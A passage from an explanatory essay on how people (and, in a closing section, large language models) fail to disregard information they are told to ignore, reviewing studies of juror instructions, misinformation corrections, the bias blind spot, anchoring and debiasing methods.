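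People did much better with obscure facts about the War of 1812, a later conflict between the United States and Britain. They could disregard these facts when asked, and a further experiment showed that they had not forgotten them. Another experiment tested memory for sources directly and found that people were better at telling which facts they had read when the facts were about the War of 1812.

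New facts about a familiar subject can be hard to separate from what a person already knew. Suppose a reader knew ten facts about the Revolutionary War and has just learned five more from an essay. To answer questions as she would have before reading it, she has to pick out those five, but they may now seem like things she has known since school. With an unfamiliar war, she has no older knowledge to confuse with the new facts, so almost anything she knows about it must have come from the essay.

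The better people absorb information by connecting it to what they already know, the harder it may be for them to disregard it.

The two wars differ in more than familiarity, so the comparison can't prove that source confusion caused the different results. But Marks and Arkes also tested and rejected the idea that people who seemed to disregard the facts were only withholding them to please the experimenters. In the last experiment, a debiasing technique helped people discount familiar information, so their failure to do so in the first was not inevitable.

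### Evidence that jurors must ignore

Jurors sometimes hear evidence the law does not allow, such as hearsay or an unlawfully obtained confession. The judge usually tells them to disregard it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* notes that appeal courts repeatedly accept such instructions as enough to protect a defendant's rights.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in a meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate its influence. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for the ruling.

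Verdicts are a crude measure of how much people correct for information they were told to disregard. Suppose a juror will convict only if she is at least 90% sure the defendant is guilty. The admissible evidence alone would make her 60% sure, but an inadmissible confession raises that to 98%.

- If she takes off 5 points, she still convicts, and the instruction seems to have done nothing.
- If she takes off 10 points, she acquits, and the instruction seems to have worked perfectly, although most of the confession's influence remains.
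- If she takes off 60 points, she also acquits, and nobody can see that she has overcorrected.

Studies that record only verdicts can therefore miss both partial corrections and excessive ones.

Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000), in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*, apply the flexible correction model to the courtroom. The model holds that jurors told to disregard evidence try to remove whatever influence they *think* it had. A juror who believes she gave a confession little weight will hardly change her mind, while one who thinks it made her furious may overcorrect and become too lenient. A judge who stressed how badly such evidence misleads people would help the first juror but might make the second one's error worse. The article draws on support for the model from outside the courtroom, so its claims about jurors are mostly predictions.

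Strack and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Thomas, cite a finding that mock jurors corrected more for discredited evidence when it pointed to guilt. This resembles their own results and those for the disliked speaker, where people corrected mostly for influences that had made them harsher. But in criminal trials, the law tells jurors to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, so a juror who isn't sure whether she has put a confession out of her mind may acquit to be safe. She would appear to correct well for incriminating evidence and badly for evidence of innocence. Experimenters could check this by using a civil dispute, where a mistake in either direction is about equally serious.

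Some jurors may not be trying to correct at all. Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn argue that people often deliberately use information that researchers think they should ignore. In an experiment described on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 571 people considered a criminal case. The experiment varied the judge's reason for telling them to ignore some incriminating evidence. Dietvorst and Simonsohn conclude that people can often ignore such information when they want to.

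Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* describes another experiment by Dietvorst and Simonsohn, based on earlier research in which people had failed to set aside extra knowledge about a company. The original researchers had assumed that this knowledge was irrelevant to the task. Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people whether someone with the extra knowledge or someone without it would do better at the task, and an overwhelming majority chose the person with it. If participants in the original research thought the same, they had a sensible reason to use what they knew.

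Some jurors in the meta-analysis probably used the evidence they were told to disregard because they wanted to, so they were not contaminated in Wilson and Brekke's sense. This explanation is much less convincing for the students given false scores, who had no reason to want a random number to affect how they saw themselves.

### Corrected news reports

People can continue to rely on information after it has been corrected, even when they have good reason to accept the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read that a warehouse fire had started near volatile materials in a closet, and later that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction, but when asked why the fire was so intense, or why an insurer might refuse to pay, they still mentioned the materials or the owners' negligence.

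Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether a warning helps people disregard misinformation. They gave 125 students fourteen short messages about a minibus accident. The fourth stated that the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. The eleventh message withdrew this claim for four of the five groups.

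Two groups also read a warning before they started. One group read a general warning that the media don't always check facts before releasing them. The other read a specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave two examples. A fifth group got no warning, but learned from the correction that the passengers were college hockey players on their way home from a victory party.

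The students spent fifteen minutes on another task, then answered twenty questions, such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old.

| What the group read | Answers that relied on the false report (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 |
| Correction only | 4.04 |
| Correction and general warning | 3.36 |
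| Correction and specific warning | 2.12 |
| Correction naming the real passengers | 2.22 |

The correction alone reduced these answers by about a fifth, which could have been due to chance. The correction and the specific warning together reduced them by 58%. The general warning had no reliable effect across the whole group, though it seemed to help those who remembered the correction.

The warned students wrote about as much as the students who got only the correction, and they remembered the other facts of the accident equally well, so they had not just become more cautious about everything.

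In a second experiment, Ecker and colleagues gave 42 students the specific warning and told them who the passengers really were. The students still relied on the false report 1.04 times on average, and 17 did so at least once. Another group, who read from the start that the passengers were hockey players, never mentioned old age, so these answers must have come from the false report. Disbelief in the correction did not explain them either. Among the 17 students who answered questions about the correction afterwards, those who believed it gave as many such answers as those who doubted it.

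This specific warning worked somewhat better than most warnings about anchors, perhaps partly because the students could check their answers against a fact. Before writing that the passengers were too frail to climb out, a student could ask herself whether she had any reason to think they were frail. She would have no similar fact to check if she were guessing the number of physicians in a phone book.

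But the student has to notice that frailty is part of the false report, even though the correction doesn't mention it. Some students wrote that the authorities had informed the passengers' *children*, which would be natural for elderly passengers but odd for college hockey players. That answer doesn't contain the word "elderly", so a student who is watching for the word could easily fail to notice that the answer relies on the false report.

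Saying who the passengers really were helps for a related reason. On the usual account, people build a mental model of an event and dislike leaving a gap in it. Saying only that the passengers were not elderly leaves such a gap, whereas saying that they were drunken hockey players gives another explanation for why the bus was hard to empty. The replacement seems to have to come with the report. Ecker and colleagues describe a study in which people thought up their own alternatives after a correction and relied on the false information just as much.

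Meta-analyses agree that corrections usually fail to remove all of the influence of misinformation. In one, quoted by Miketta, Chan and colleagues (2017) advise people trying to correct misinformation to "keep expectations low". Another, by Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), looked specifically at continued influence and found that some remained after correction, on average, but only a small amount. The most striking laboratory examples may therefore give an exaggerated impression of the effect. Corrections may also work better than advance warnings. In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, both helped, but refuting false claims after people had read them helped more than warning people beforehand.

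### Naming the false details

People can also stop believing something without losing the memory of it. Greenspan and Loftus describe an experiment in which interviewers led people to remember a childhood hot air balloon ride that had never happened. When the interviewers admitted this, over half of those with the false memory gave it up, and another 38% kept the memory but no longer believed it. One of them accepted that the ride never happened and added, "But I really still have images of the balloon."

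In their first experiment, Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 students a video of a theft and then asked some of them misleading questions. One question implied that a woman's grey jacket was red, and another implied that the thief had taken a camera, when he had taken a wallet. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some students still gave the false answers.

Their second experiment, with 439 people online, tested a fuller debriefing that explained how memory errors arise. When the debriefing also named and described the false details, it eliminated their effect on people's memories, which an ordinary debriefing did not do.

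Suppose a misleading question implies that a thief stole a camera, when the stolen item was a wallet. If experimenters later tell people only that some details were false, people have to search everything they remember for those details. If experimenters tell them the camera was false, they no longer have to search. If they also learn that the thief took a wallet, they can rebuild the memory from information that the misleading question did not affect.

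The researchers could list the false details because they had planted them, but they could not have listed what each person inferred from them. A witness who believed the thief took a camera might have decided that the victim was a tourist, and then that the thief had been waiting for one. Telling her that he took a wallet would correct her answer about what he stole, but she would have to remember how she reached the other two conclusions to see that she should drop them too.

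## What people notice about influences on their own judgment

Psychologists have tested how well people notice influences on their judgment by asking how much something affected it and comparing the answers with the differences between experimental groups.

### Ratings of an anchor's influence

After the students gave an estimate, Wilson and colleagues asked them how much the number they had seen had affected their own answer, and how much it affected other people's. A rating of 5 meant no effect, and higher ratings meant the number had raised estimates.

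| Experiment | Effect on oneself | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Study 3, copying out numbers | 5.15 | 5.74 |
| Study 4, prize for the physician question | 5.18 | 5.63 |
| Study 4, prize for a different question | 5.75 | 5.33 |
| Study 5, warnings | 5.23 | 5.53 |

The students in Study 5 thought on average that the anchor had barely affected them, and that it had affected others slightly more. A mean near 5, the rating for no effect, could result from some students reporting that the anchor raised their estimates and others that it lowered them. But the published statistics imply that about 150 of some 367 students chose exactly 5. Their estimates averaged 365 physicians, compared with 219 among students who saw no anchor, so at least some of them were wrong to think the anchor had not affected them.

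Students who reported more influence did tend to give higher estimates (*r* = 0.26), but their ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in estimates. Wilson and colleagues warn that this correlation doesn't show that anyone noticed the anchor affecting their estimate. A student who has just written 1,200 can see that it is suspiciously close to 1,930 and infer, as an observer could, that the anchor influenced her estimate.

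If students did reason this way, those who would have guessed low anyway were more likely to report that the anchor had no effect. The anchor may then have raised that group's estimates by more than 146 physicians, the difference between 365 and 219.

The warnings changed students' beliefs about how large numbers affect other people's estimates. Students who had heard, falsely, that large numbers lower estimates rated the effect on others at 4.92, while those who got a correct warning after the comparison or after their first estimate rated it at about 6. But students' ratings of the effect on themselves hardly differed between the groups.

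This is odd for the students who got the warning last, because they lowered their estimates afterwards, which they had no reason to do if they thought the anchor hadn't affected them. They may have been rating their revised answers, which they believed they had already corrected. The question doesn't distinguish "it never affected me" from "I have dealt with it", but a student who believes either has no reason to correct any further.

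The prize in Study 4 seems to have made students feel less biased without reducing their bias. Students competing on the physician question thought the anchor had affected them less than it affected others, while students competing on the other question thought it had affected them more. Yet the anchor appeared to affect both groups about equally. Wilson and colleagues suggest that students who tried harder felt less influenced. Only 22 people gave these ratings, so the result needs repeating.

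In Study 3, 86% of the students who had copied out numbers reported no effect on their estimates of cancer cases. Within this group, the average estimate was 3,110 among those who had copied five pages and 1,402 among those who had copied one. The difference suggests that they missed a real influence, but attempts to replicate other incidental anchors have failed, and if the copied numbers had no effect, the 86% were right. Study 5 is safer evidence that people overlook influences on their judgment, because it used a much better established kind of anchor.

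### The bias blind spot

People also tend to think they are less prone to bias in general than others are, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. They called each one an "effect" or "tendency" rather than a "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75.

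Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, but the students still rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85. If everyone had judged accurately, the two figures would have been about the same, since the raters were members of the class.

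These students did not claim to be any better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or over-optimistic plans for finishing their work. People usually find out about such failings, because the deadline passes or their hands shake. Someone who has judged a proposal too harshly because a rival made it gets no such sign. Pronin and colleagues therefore argue that the blind spot comes partly from a lack of evidence and not only from vanity. But they had trouble separating the two explanations, because when they surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases, the biases that people seldom catch themselves committing were mostly also the ones that look worst.

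Pronin and colleagues then tested how people respond to reading about a bias they have just shown. They asked 91 students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how they thought the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 24% thought they had rated themselves too favorably, 63% thought their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

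Some of those who stood by their ratings were no doubt right. But if only about half of the 91 were better than average, more than 30 of the 79 must have been wrong, and only 19 admitted it, though nobody can say which individuals were mistaken. Most people could also be better than average by their own standards, if they have different ideas of what being considerate involves.

The last experiment avoids part of this problem by having people judge each other. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. The experimenter then described this self-serving tendency and asked each student how much the scores had influenced their own opinion of the test and their partner's.

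Students in those 15 pairs rated the influence on their partner at 4.30 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the influence on themselves at 3.57. Every student was also somebody's partner, so accurate ratings would have had the same average. Students did acknowledge some influence on themselves. The difference came mainly from the high scorers, who seem to have easily seen why someone with a low score would dismiss the test. When students were asked about a "self-protective" tendency instead of the influence of the score, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

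The main finding has held up much better than most priming research. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the classmate survey and the study of the six traits in preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00, compared with 0.86 in the original). After reading about the tendency to rate one's own traits too favourably, only 18% of the 621 people in the largest sample accepted that they had done so. That figure isn't directly comparable with the original 24%, because it includes people who hadn't rated themselves above average and so may not have overrated themselves.

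Unlike in the original study, people in the replication also thought they were less prone than others to procrastination and the other familiar failings, though this gap was smaller (*d* = 0.34). Pronin and colleagues probably missed this gap because they had only 30 students. Visible evidence of a failing therefore seems to reduce the blind spot without removing it.

A later review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007), attributes the blind spot partly to people's reliance on introspection. They examine their own thoughts for bias but find little sign of it, because bias tends to work outside consciousness. They also assume that they see reality directly, so they attribute disagreement to the other person's bias.

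Ms. Green would look for hostility towards black people in her thoughts about Mr. Jones and find only that he had seemed arrogant. A partner who had watched her turn down several black candidates in a row might suspect prejudice at once, without any access to her thoughts. She has more information than the partner, but much of it doesn't help her tell whether prejudice influenced her judgment.

### Knowing about a tendency and knowing its effect on one answer

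Even a person without a blind spot might be unable to correct a particular judgment. If Ms. Green learned from her firm's records that she scores black candidates two points lower, on average, than her colleagues do, she could report her tendency accurately and still not know how far off her score for Mr. Jones was.

Someone who says she didn't notice any influence on her judgment may be describing her experience accurately. Her report isn't dishonest, but it is poor evidence about what caused her judgment, and more sincerity or effort wouldn't make it better evidence.

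Experiments can only partly check self-reports. An average estimate of 365 shows that some students who reported no effect were wrong, but not which ones. Ratings above 5 are even harder to check, because nobody knows how many physicians a rating of 6 represents. Experimenters could instead ask students what they would have guessed without seeing the number, and compare the average answer with 219. But the students would still have the number in mind, so it might bias that guess too.

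Many of the students who got the warning late accepted that anchors push up other people's estimates, but they failed to apply this belief to themselves. A student with no special evidence about herself would do best to assume that the anchor had affected her about as much as it affects everyone else. She still wouldn't know the error in her own answer, but she would no longer assume that there was none.

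### Memory for one's own recent behaviour

People might try to detect a bias by checking their judgment against something they know firsthand, such as what they did a minute ago. In *What have I just done?*, Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015) tested in six studies whether anchors distort such knowledge too.

In one study, 142 students followed an experimenter up a flight of 23 stairs and then said how many they had climbed. Those given no anchor averaged 23.21. Those first asked whether it was more or less than 11 averaged 19.87, and those asked about 35 averaged 28.00. In another study, 109 people correctly solved 22 easy sums. After Cheek and colleagues asked them whether they had solved more or less than 33, their estimates averaged about 29.

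People might have taken these anchors as hints, so Cheek and colleagues repeated both studies with absurd anchors, including negative numbers of stairs and negative sums. The anchors still had an effect, although the effect for the sums was not statistically significant when the analysis included people who had made mistakes or failed attention checks.

The sixth study compared judgments about oneself with judgments about someone else. One student in each of 97 pairs solved 18 simple mazes while the other watched, and then both estimated how many the solver had completed. Across solvers and observers, their estimates averaged 12.97 after an anchor of 9, 16.05 with no anchor, and 18.63 after an anchor of 27. Cheek and colleagues found no evidence that the anchors affected solvers less than observers.

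With about 32 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the solvers. The observers also had an unusually good view, since they had nothing to do except watch. The solvers were concentrating on the mazes, so they may have known no more than the observers about how many there were. A student who had done the mazes alone a week earlier might still remember them better than an outsider could guess. The stairs finding is more worrying for anyone who hopes to detect a bias by checking their memory, because people's unaided estimates were accurate on average and a single question was enough to shift them.

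### Thoughts whose source is hard to trace

None of these studies explains why people notice some influences and miss others. Mussweiler and Neumann (2000), in *Sources of Mental Contamination*, proposed that noticing an influence depends on how people work out where a thought came from. They argued that contamination is more likely when its source resembles the source of the thoughts that belong in the judgment. They applied this idea by comparing primes that people generate themselves with primes that somebody else provides.

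The students who judged Thomas had heard the priming words on a tape, so a reminder of the tape could lead them to suspect the words. If they had come up with "dishonourable" themselves, as the answer to a puzzle, they would have found it harder to tell the word apart from their own thoughts about Thomas. They would then have been more likely to treat it as part of their opinion of him.

Priming studies have a poor replication record, so any test of this idea that uses primes is open to the same doubt. But Marks and Arkes didn't rely on primes, and their results fit the idea well, since their readers found facts about a familiar war harder to disregard than facts about an obscure one. The idea would also explain why debriefed students held on to beliefs about firefighters more firmly when they had written the explanation themselves.

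People may be able to keep out an influence without finding its source. Santos, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Something in the Way You Primed Me*, flashed words about friendliness or intelligence on a screen for 80 milliseconds each, then asked 80 students to pick the traits that best described computer programmers or childcare workers. The words made the students more likely to choose related traits outside the group's usual stereotype, and none thought the flashes had affected their choices.

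In a further experiment, the words had no effect on students who had called the stereotype to mind just before the flashes. Santos and colleagues argue that these students could reject a stray idea because it didn't match the beliefs they had just expressed, even though they couldn't know where the idea came from. When the researchers gave students reason to think their earlier answers were no longer a good guide to their beliefs, the words influenced them again.

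These experiments depend on subliminal priming, so they need a large independent replication before anyone relies on them. The students may also have repeated what they had said a few minutes earlier, which would have kept the flashed words from affecting their answers but preserved any bias already there.

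## Methods that reduce a bias without relying on a warning

A warning leaves people with an answer that may already be biased, and they have to guess how much to adjust it. Other methods change the information that goes into the answer, much as recomputation does, so people don't have to guess the size of the bias.

### Listing reasons against an anchor

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested one such method, considering the opposite, on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with over ten years in the business. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to each expert's workplace, said his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. He then asked whether that was too high or too low, and what they thought the car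 was worth.

Half of the experts got an extra question before they named a price. The experimenter said a friend thought 5,000 marks was too high, or 2,800 too low, and asked for arguments against the figure.

| Average estimate (marks) | After hearing 2,800 | After hearing 5,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra question | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Asked for arguments against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

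The extra question removed two-thirds of the anchoring effect, even though nobody had told the experts about anchoring or asked them to correct for it. An expert who has just pointed out the car's age and mileage has those facts in mind when he names a price, whether or not he suspects that the customer's figure has influenced him. But each group had only 15 men, and the reduction was barely statistically significant.

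The friend's opinion makes the result harder to interpret. A mechanic might think it rude to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he hopes, and the friend's doubts would make it easier to say so. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that politeness can't explain why the question also raised estimates after the low figure, since it isn't rude to tell an owner that his car is worth more. However, the experts may also have treated the friend's view as a second opinion on the price, and that opinion always pointed away from the anchor.

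Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, got similar results without involving a friend. In the spring of 1993, they asked 172 students how likely the United States was to send troops to the former Yugoslavia within a year. The students first compared the likelihood with an anchor of 30% or 70%. Some then wrote a reason that fitted the anchor, some wrote a reason against it, and some wrote nothing.

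| Average estimate | After 30% | After 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 29.5% | 53.5% | 24.0 points |
| Reason that fitted the anchor | 28.8% | 46.0% | 17.2 points |
| Reason against the anchor | 35.3% | 41.5% | 6.2 points |

Asking students who had seen 70% for reasons why troops would go did not raise their estimates. It should have if students took such requests as hints about the right answer. Chapman and Johnson argue that people already think of reasons that fit an anchor, so asking for more of them changes little. They found the same pattern when the anchor was the last two digits of each student's social security number.

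Another of their experiments used a prompt that didn't require people to know which way the anchor had pushed them. Twenty-four students compared each of various apartments with a very good or a very bad one, then said how much rent they would pay for it. Some had to pick the feature on which the two apartments differed most, and they were the only group in which the comparison had no reliable effect on the rent. A computer recorded which descriptions the students looked at. They normally spent longest on the features that resembled the other apartment, but those who were looking for differences spent longest on the features that differed. The groups were tiny, but this is fairly direct evidence that the prompt changed the information people used.

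### How far the method corrects

Considering the opposite adds a second influence, which may be weaker or stronger than the first. In their other experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students about two political events, such as whether Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election. The students compared the chances with a figure they believed was random, either 20% or 80%. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none.

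Without arguments, estimates after the high anchor were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low anchor. When the arguments opposed the anchor, estimates after the high anchor were 0.38 standard deviations below those after the low one. These averages suggest that the students overcorrected, as people have done with primes, but the evidence is weak because the groups had about ten people each and the researchers didn't test this comparison. Arguments that agreed with the anchor also moved estimates, contrary to what Chapman and Johnson found.

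Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment less accurate. The method doesn't require people to estimate the size of a bias, but they can still correct for one they don't have. If the café owner's charm hadn't affected Marta, listing reasons why his café might fail could make her forecast too low.

*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these tests, a survey experiment with 1,221 British public managers and employees. In one scenario, people set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance out of 100. Some had to give two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low.

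| Average answer | Low anchor | High anchor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reply, no reasons | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
| Days to reply, two reasons | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating, no reasons | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

Giving reasons reduced the anchoring effect by 31% in the first scenario and 47% in the second. These reductions are smaller than the car experts' but more trustworthy, because each group had about 300 people. Neither scenario has a correct answer, so the results show that people relied less on the anchor but not whether they judged better. The researchers also told people in the question whether the anchor was too high or too low, so some may simply have believed them.

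Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two reasons because longer lists can backfire. In an earlier study of hindsight bias, listing two reasons helped but listing ten did not. People who struggle to think of more reasons may conclude that the anchor was right.

### Whether the method needs its theory

Mussweiler and colleagues derived the method from the selective accessibility model, which is now in doubt because one of its key findings failed to replicate, according to FORRT. The method doesn't depend on the model, because the experiments measured its effect on people's estimates directly and other theories of anchoring can explain that effect. If people adjust away from an anchor until they reach a plausible value, thinking of a reason why 5,000 marks is too high gives them grounds to adjust further. If anchors matter most when people know little, thinking of relevant facts should make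 an estimate steadier. But if the model is wrong, researchers lose a guide to where the method will work and how many reasons to ask for.

### Knowing the answer beforehand

Prior knowledge may also protect people from bias. In the first study by Wilson and colleagues, the number 1,930 swayed only people who knew little about the United Nations. The 116 students rated their own knowledge on a nine-point scale, and those in the more knowledgeable half gave fairly accurate answers with or without the anchor. Presumably many already had a rough figure in memory. A student who remembers that the United Nations has about 160 members has an uncontaminated answer and doesn't need to construct one while thinking about 1,930.

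The evidence that knowledge gives protection is weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't control which students were knowledgeable. The students also rated their knowledge after answering, and writing down an absurdly high number might have made a student less sure of what she knew. That could produce the same pattern even if knowledge gave no protection. A better test would be to teach half of the students the number of members a week earlier.

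Experts can still be influenced by an anchor when they don't already know the answer. The mechanics knew a lot about cars, but none of them knew what this particular Opel was worth, and without the extra question the anchors moved their estimates by more than a quarter of its value. Mussweiler and colleagues also describe a study in which experienced estate agents inspected a house before valuing it. Their valuations still differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value, depending on the asking price they had seen.

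Ms. Green's years of interviewing wouldn't protect her either, since she has no stored answer about Mr. Jones. She could create one by marking a sample of his written work before she met him. Nothing she felt in the interview could then affect that score, though other biases could still affect her marking.

### Keeping the information out

The surest way to avoid being influenced by something is never to encounter it. In blind review, the person making a judgment doesn't see details that should not affect it. Ms. Green's firm could remove the names from written work before she marked it. A court could do something similar by having one judge decide whether evidence is admissible and another hear the case. In the notation used earlier, *b* is then zero, so there is nothing to correct.

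In their second study, Wilson and colleagues measured how much exposure matters. They gave all but a comparison group of the 549 students an identification number of about 1,930, and varied how closely students had to attend to it. Students then estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. The number had a large effect on estimates when students first compared it with the number of physicians (*r* = 0.48), a moderate effect when they checked whether it was above 1,920 or 1,940 (*r* = 0.29), and a small effect when they only noted the colour of the ink (*r* = 0.16). The estimates of students who counted its digits didn't differ reliably from those of students who had no number.

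The students who paid less attention to the number were less biased by it, without trying to resist it. The smaller effects are doubtful, because other researchers have failed to replicate the influence of incidental numbers. If those effects aren't real, limiting attention is an easier method to apply, because a glance at an irrelevant number wouldn't bias people's judgments.

Experimenters can leave out an identification number without losing anything, but information is harder to remove in real cases. Ms. Green can't interview Mr. Jones without meeting him, and even his written work might mention a college or club that suggests his race. Whoever removes the information also has to see it first, and may be biased about what to remove. Hiding relevant information, such as a privileged admission, can make the judgment less accurate. Hiding information also doesn't help someone who has already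 seen it.

### Training with feedback

Unlike a warning, training can show people how biased their own answers were. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared a half-hour video with a computer game that took about an hour. The video explained several biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering other anchors. In the game, players made decisions while investigating a crime, learned how biased those decisions had been, and then practised on new problems.

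One of their two experiments covered anchoring. Of the 238 people who completed the training, 192 took another test twelve weeks later.

| Reduction in anchoring (standard deviations) | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After twelve weeks | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The improvement lasted, but personal feedback added nothing to the video's effect on anchoring. The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests, although the questions were different each time.

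In the other experiment, feedback did help reduce the bias blind spot. The game reduced it by 0.98 standard deviations immediately and 0.89 after eight weeks, while the video reduced it by 0.49 both times. This fits the idea that people think they are unusually unbiased partly because they rarely see evidence of their own bias.

People may do well on a test of bias because they know what it measures. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested business students in Paris on a case that none of them linked to the training. The students had to decide whether a racing team should compete, despite a risk of engine failure, or withdraw. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and seemed inconclusive. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine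 would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. The researchers adapted the case from an existing one based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. The game taught players to look for evidence against their first idea. A student who did this would look at the second graph, without needing to estimate how biased she had been.

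The students chose their own training sessions, so the more careful ones might have signed up early. Sellier and colleagues addressed this by looking at the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. The difference was larger in this group, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

It is less clear whether the benefit in the case lasted. Among the 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race. They did not do reliably worse than the recently trained students, but with so few people, they did not do clearly better than the untrained students. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, adds that the students may have learned a specific trick for testing hypotheses rather than a general resistance to bias.

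*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) tested a longer course, comparing students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules, such as ignoring money that one can't recover, and gave students repeated practice and feedback. It substantially reduced four of the five errors tested, and the gains persisted on new questions sixteen months later. Students chose their own classes here too. More importantly for contamination, these errors come from using a poor rule. Bishop and colleagues distinguish them from biases that come from associations, such as stereotypes, which their class did not target.

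*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of training in educational settings. The average benefit was small, at 0.26 standard deviations, and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods.

### What each method requires

Considering the opposite and relying on prior knowledge both require information that the influence hasn't affected. The mechanics had such information because they could look at the Opel again. If Ms. Green has only her memory of the interview, any reasons she finds for hiring Mr. Jones will come from the same impression she distrusts. His written work would be a better source.

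A hiring manager can't set up blind review on her own, because she would have to look at the information about candidates to know what to hide. Her firm would have to arrange it before she met any of them.

Feedback requires someone else to measure the interviewer's errors. The designers of a training game can do this because they wrote the problems and know the answers, but nobody at the firm knows what score Mr. Jones deserved. The partners could compare her scores with those of colleagues who interviewed the same people, and over many candidates they might find that she marks black applicants lower than the others do. But if her colleagues share the bias, the comparison won't reveal it.

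## Experiments that tell language models about a bias

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the prompt a user gives it. Either can bias an answer. An anchor in the prompt affects only that conversation, and deleting it removes the influence, but a tendency in the weights, such as rating some groups of job applicants lower than others, carries over to every conversation.

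Researchers can measure a bias more directly in a model than in a person. A model in these experiments keeps nothing from one run to the next, so researchers can ask it the same question many times, with and without the anchor. To test for a trained tendency, they can change one detail, such as the name on a résumé, and nothing else. These comparisons let them estimate *b*, in the notation used earlier, for a single judge.

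### Telling a model to ignore an anchor

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested three OpenAI models on 62 questions from a forecasting game, which other researchers had used to study anchoring in people. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 p.m. on Sunday. The first hint was that it had been 68°F at the same time a week earlier. The second hint was the anchor, either one forecaster's prediction of 60°F or another's of 76°F. Other questions used facts as anchors, such as a share's highest or lowest price in the previous week. Lou and Sun ran each version thirty times.

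The anchoring index is the gap between the answers given after high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. GPT-4 averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people on the same questions.

The forecasters' predictions had the most consistent effect, so Lou and Sun tested four remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the twelve questions that included a prediction. They asked the models to reason step by step, to set out general principles before answering, to ignore the prediction, or to reflect on their answer and improve it. None of these effectively reduced the bias. On one question, the two predictions were 16 apart, and GPT-4o's answers were 15.3 apart without a remedy. The gap between its answers was 15.9 with step-by-step reasoning, 15.6 with the instruction to ignore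 the prediction, and 14.9 with reflection.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore the prediction widened the gap between its answers on nine of the twelve questions. This may be partly because the instruction said the prediction came from an expert, which is a reason to trust it. GPT-4's results were mixed.

The models also may not have been biased. Someone who knows little about Sunday's weather might sensibly move their forecast towards another forecaster's prediction. The instruction to ignore the prediction makes its influence unwanted, at least by the user, but a model can fail to follow that instruction and still make a reasonable forecast.

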